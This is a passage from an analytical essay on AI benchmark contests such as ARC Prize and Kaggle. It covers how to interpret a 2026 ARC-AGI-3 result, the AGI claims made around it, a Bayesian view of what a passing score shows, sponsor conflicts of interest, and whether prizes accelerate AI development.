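A contest can also use human judges. Experts mark complete proofs in the AI Mathematical Olympiad's newer contest, and ARC Prize gives awards for papers. But human judging is difficult when there are many entries. If each of the 1,455 teams in ARC Prize 2025 had submitted research that took a day to assess, one expert would have needed about six years of full-time work to judge it all. Organisers could use an automatic test to choose finalists, but that would exclude any entry that was good only at the parts a computer can't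 score.

Astra's other results also suggest that success in short games doesn't carry over fully to practical work. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, cites OpenAI's own scores for Astra of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, but a model that wins almost every ARC-AGI-3 game still fails many other tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, may even have become less useful as it became more intelligent. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged that it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", though this is one user's impression.

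The objection is largely right about today's contests. Their scores show how well systems do on tasks that a computer can check, so conclusions about long, open-ended work require separate evidence.

### Does solving ARC-AGI-3 show AGI?

The dispute after Astra's launch was partly about its score, but mostly about what even a perfect score would prove. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, emphasises how much the score depended on the harness.

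Puzzle games provide little direct evidence about whether a system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's leaders also didn't agree on how much the label matters. Greg Brockman, its president, said of AGI that, personally, "I do think we're there", but AGI Society points out that he gave no definition or threshold. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, while suggesting that it was "sort of" here or at least close.

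ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. By that definition, the result is mixed. Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did, but it cost about 19 times as much per game as ARC Prize paid a human tester who finished one. The games also cover only a small part of what people can learn.

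Marcus called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robust Astra's new abilities were. Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

Marcus prefers a list of ten varied tasks from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. They specified that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. In September 2026, Marcus estimated that Astra might succeed at one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

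How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how often a system that isn't AGI would also pass. Suppose every AGI would pass the test, other frontier systems pass with probability *q*, and someone's initial estimate that a system is AGI is *r*. After the system passes, the estimate should be

$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)\,q}$$

Suppose someone thinks a system has a 10% chance of being AGI, and the system then passes the test. If she thinks half of all non-AGI systems would pass, she should raise her estimate to 18%. If she thinks only 5% would pass, she should raise it to 69%. The benchmark's history suggests that *q*, the share of non-AGI systems that would pass, is high, because models did very well on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without most researchers concluding that they were AGI. If a system fails, the estimate should drop to zero, provided the test was fair and every AGI would pass.

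ARC Prize's earlier statements mostly fit this asymmetry. According to The Decoder, when ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, it wrote of the gap between AI and people, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." That makes closing the gap necessary for AGI, but leaves open whether closing it on one benchmark is enough. Some coverage went further, such as Semafor's headline "AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives", although Chollet had said only that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

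Critics see the planned replacement of ARC-AGI-3 as moving the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent experts of pushing the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. The research firm singles out Marcus. He helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI but answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which Forrester considers superhuman.

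The charge of moving the goalposts is weak against both ARC Prize and Marcus. ARC Prize had already said it would keep looking for gaps, and Marcus's list is older than the Hendrycks definition. Forrester is right that Marcus has supported two quite different standards, and scoring Astra on the Hendrycks scale would show whether the choice between them matters.

Forrester also set its criteria in advance, in August 2025. Its lowest stage of AGI requires a system to be effective within a specific domain under close supervision, which many people wouldn't call general. Forrester acknowledges that what Astra learns during a session is lost when the session ends. The two sides disagree mainly because they started with different criteria for AGI.

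ARC Prize's approach has no obvious end. Alberto argued in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in July 2026 that there is no AGI until models have saturated every version of ARC-AGI, and asked how many more versions anyone could create. Designers can look for tasks that people find easy and current models fail, and a long enough search may always find some. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. But a similar search would find tasks that are trivial for a computer and that most people can't do, and nobody would conclude from them that people lack general intelligence.

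A more informative measure would be how hard it is to find tasks that people can solve but models can't. ARC Prize already tries candidate games on people before choosing which to include. It could also test the best available model on every candidate that people could solve, before selecting any for difficulty, and publish the share that the model failed. A fall in that share from one version to the next would show that the gap between people and models was closing, even if the designers could still fill a benchmark with the remaining failures.

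### Hosts and sponsors with interests

Google builds models that compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it also owns Kaggle, which keeps the hidden tasks for many contests. Sculley and colleagues recommend that AI researchers rely more on competitions such as those Kaggle hosts. They disclose the ownership in their paper and thank Google and its parent company, Alphabet, for their support. Their arguments can still be sound, but readers have good reason to look for support from people who don't work at Google.

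Google owns Kaggle, so in principle it could learn about hidden tasks, choose contests that suit its models or publicise favourable results. No evidence has emerged that it has done any of this. Its most advanced models can't enter the offline contests, and the winners of many contests publish their code, so others can inspect their methods. Google's models do play against rivals in Game Arena, but Kaggle publishes those games.

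These safeguards don't show who within Google can see a hidden test. An outside body could hold the tests instead, or audit access to them. Researchers could also compare how Google's models rank on Kaggle's tests and on similar tests held elsewhere. If the models consistently ranked higher on Kaggle's, that would be a reason to investigate, though differences between the tests might explain it.

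ARC Prize has interests of its own. It asks for donations on its website, promising "visibility, access, and influence", and its list of "featured community" members includes Google and xAI, whose models it tests. Being on the list doesn't prove that a company has given money, but readers should be able to find out whether it has. The list also includes Ndea, an AI company that Chollet and Knoop founded. ARC Prize's rules give the organisation sole discretion over its prizes.

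ARC Prize's published results give little sign of favouritism towards the companies on its list. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Google's and xAI's models both scored below 1%. A subtler risk is that ARC Prize depends on developers for early access, which it needs to publish a score on the day a model comes out. Marcus complained that enthusiasts got an advance look at Astra and sceptics did not. A developer could answer this complaint by giving a critic the same early access.

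People who interpret the results have interests too. Huang's post about AGI also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units. Walsh suggested that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI systems need symbolic models of the world, and he called Astra's use of them "extraordinarily vindicating". Almost everyone with the expertise to judge a contest has some stake in AI, so the practical safeguard is to publish enough for people with different interests to check the result.

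### Contests may speed up what they measure

ARC Prize says its goals include increasing the number of researchers exploring new ideas and "accelerat[ing] the discovery of AGI". People who think AI is already advancing too quickly have reason to object. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for the industry to pace its progress. A prize for faster progress is hard to reconcile with that aim, though he was not writing about contests. Open code makes the conflict worse because nobody can withdraw a method that thousands of people have downloaded, even if companies pause their own training.

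Supporters sometimes strengthen this objection by accident. Sculley and colleagues defend independent evaluation partly because they think it has driven progress most broadly and rapidly.

One reply is that the effect is small. The ARC Prize's $2 million is tiny compared with the billions that companies spend on training, and the best contest entries have recently been well behind frontier models. This is probably right about the frontier, but it is less reassuring about access. Contests reward methods that are cheap to run on open models, and such methods are the easiest for other people to adopt, including those who would misuse them.

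Supporters defend contests against the charge of specialisation by saying that contest techniques spread widely to general systems. They can't then answer the worry that contests speed up AI development by saying that the same techniques have almost no effect. There is little evidence that the techniques spread to frontier models, so the acceleration is probably modest, but so is the benefit that supporters claim.

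The stronger reply is that people need to know what AI systems can do, and without public competitions they have to rely on developers to tell them. OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure that could help pace progress, but it calculates its figures on its own private code. A government that wanted to limit development would need measurements that don't depend on the companies it was limiting. Outsiders, whatever they thought about AGI, learned from the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores that models' abilities had changed quickly.

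That is a good argument for independent tests, but most of the benefit comes from testing frontier models, which doesn't require a prize. ARC Prize could keep its verified leaderboard and stop paying for new methods, but it would then lose most of its information about small open systems, and the public would lose the code. ARC Prize also says its aim is "safe and open AGI", so it presumably values open methods in themselves. Someone who fears that a few companies will control AI may agree, while someone more worried about misuse may not, and knowing how capable the systems are won't settle that disagreement.

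Organisers who want to measure progress without speeding it up could offer prizes for tests instead of solutions, as DeepMind and Kaggle did in 2026. Even that affects the pace of development somewhat, because developers can use a good new test as a target.
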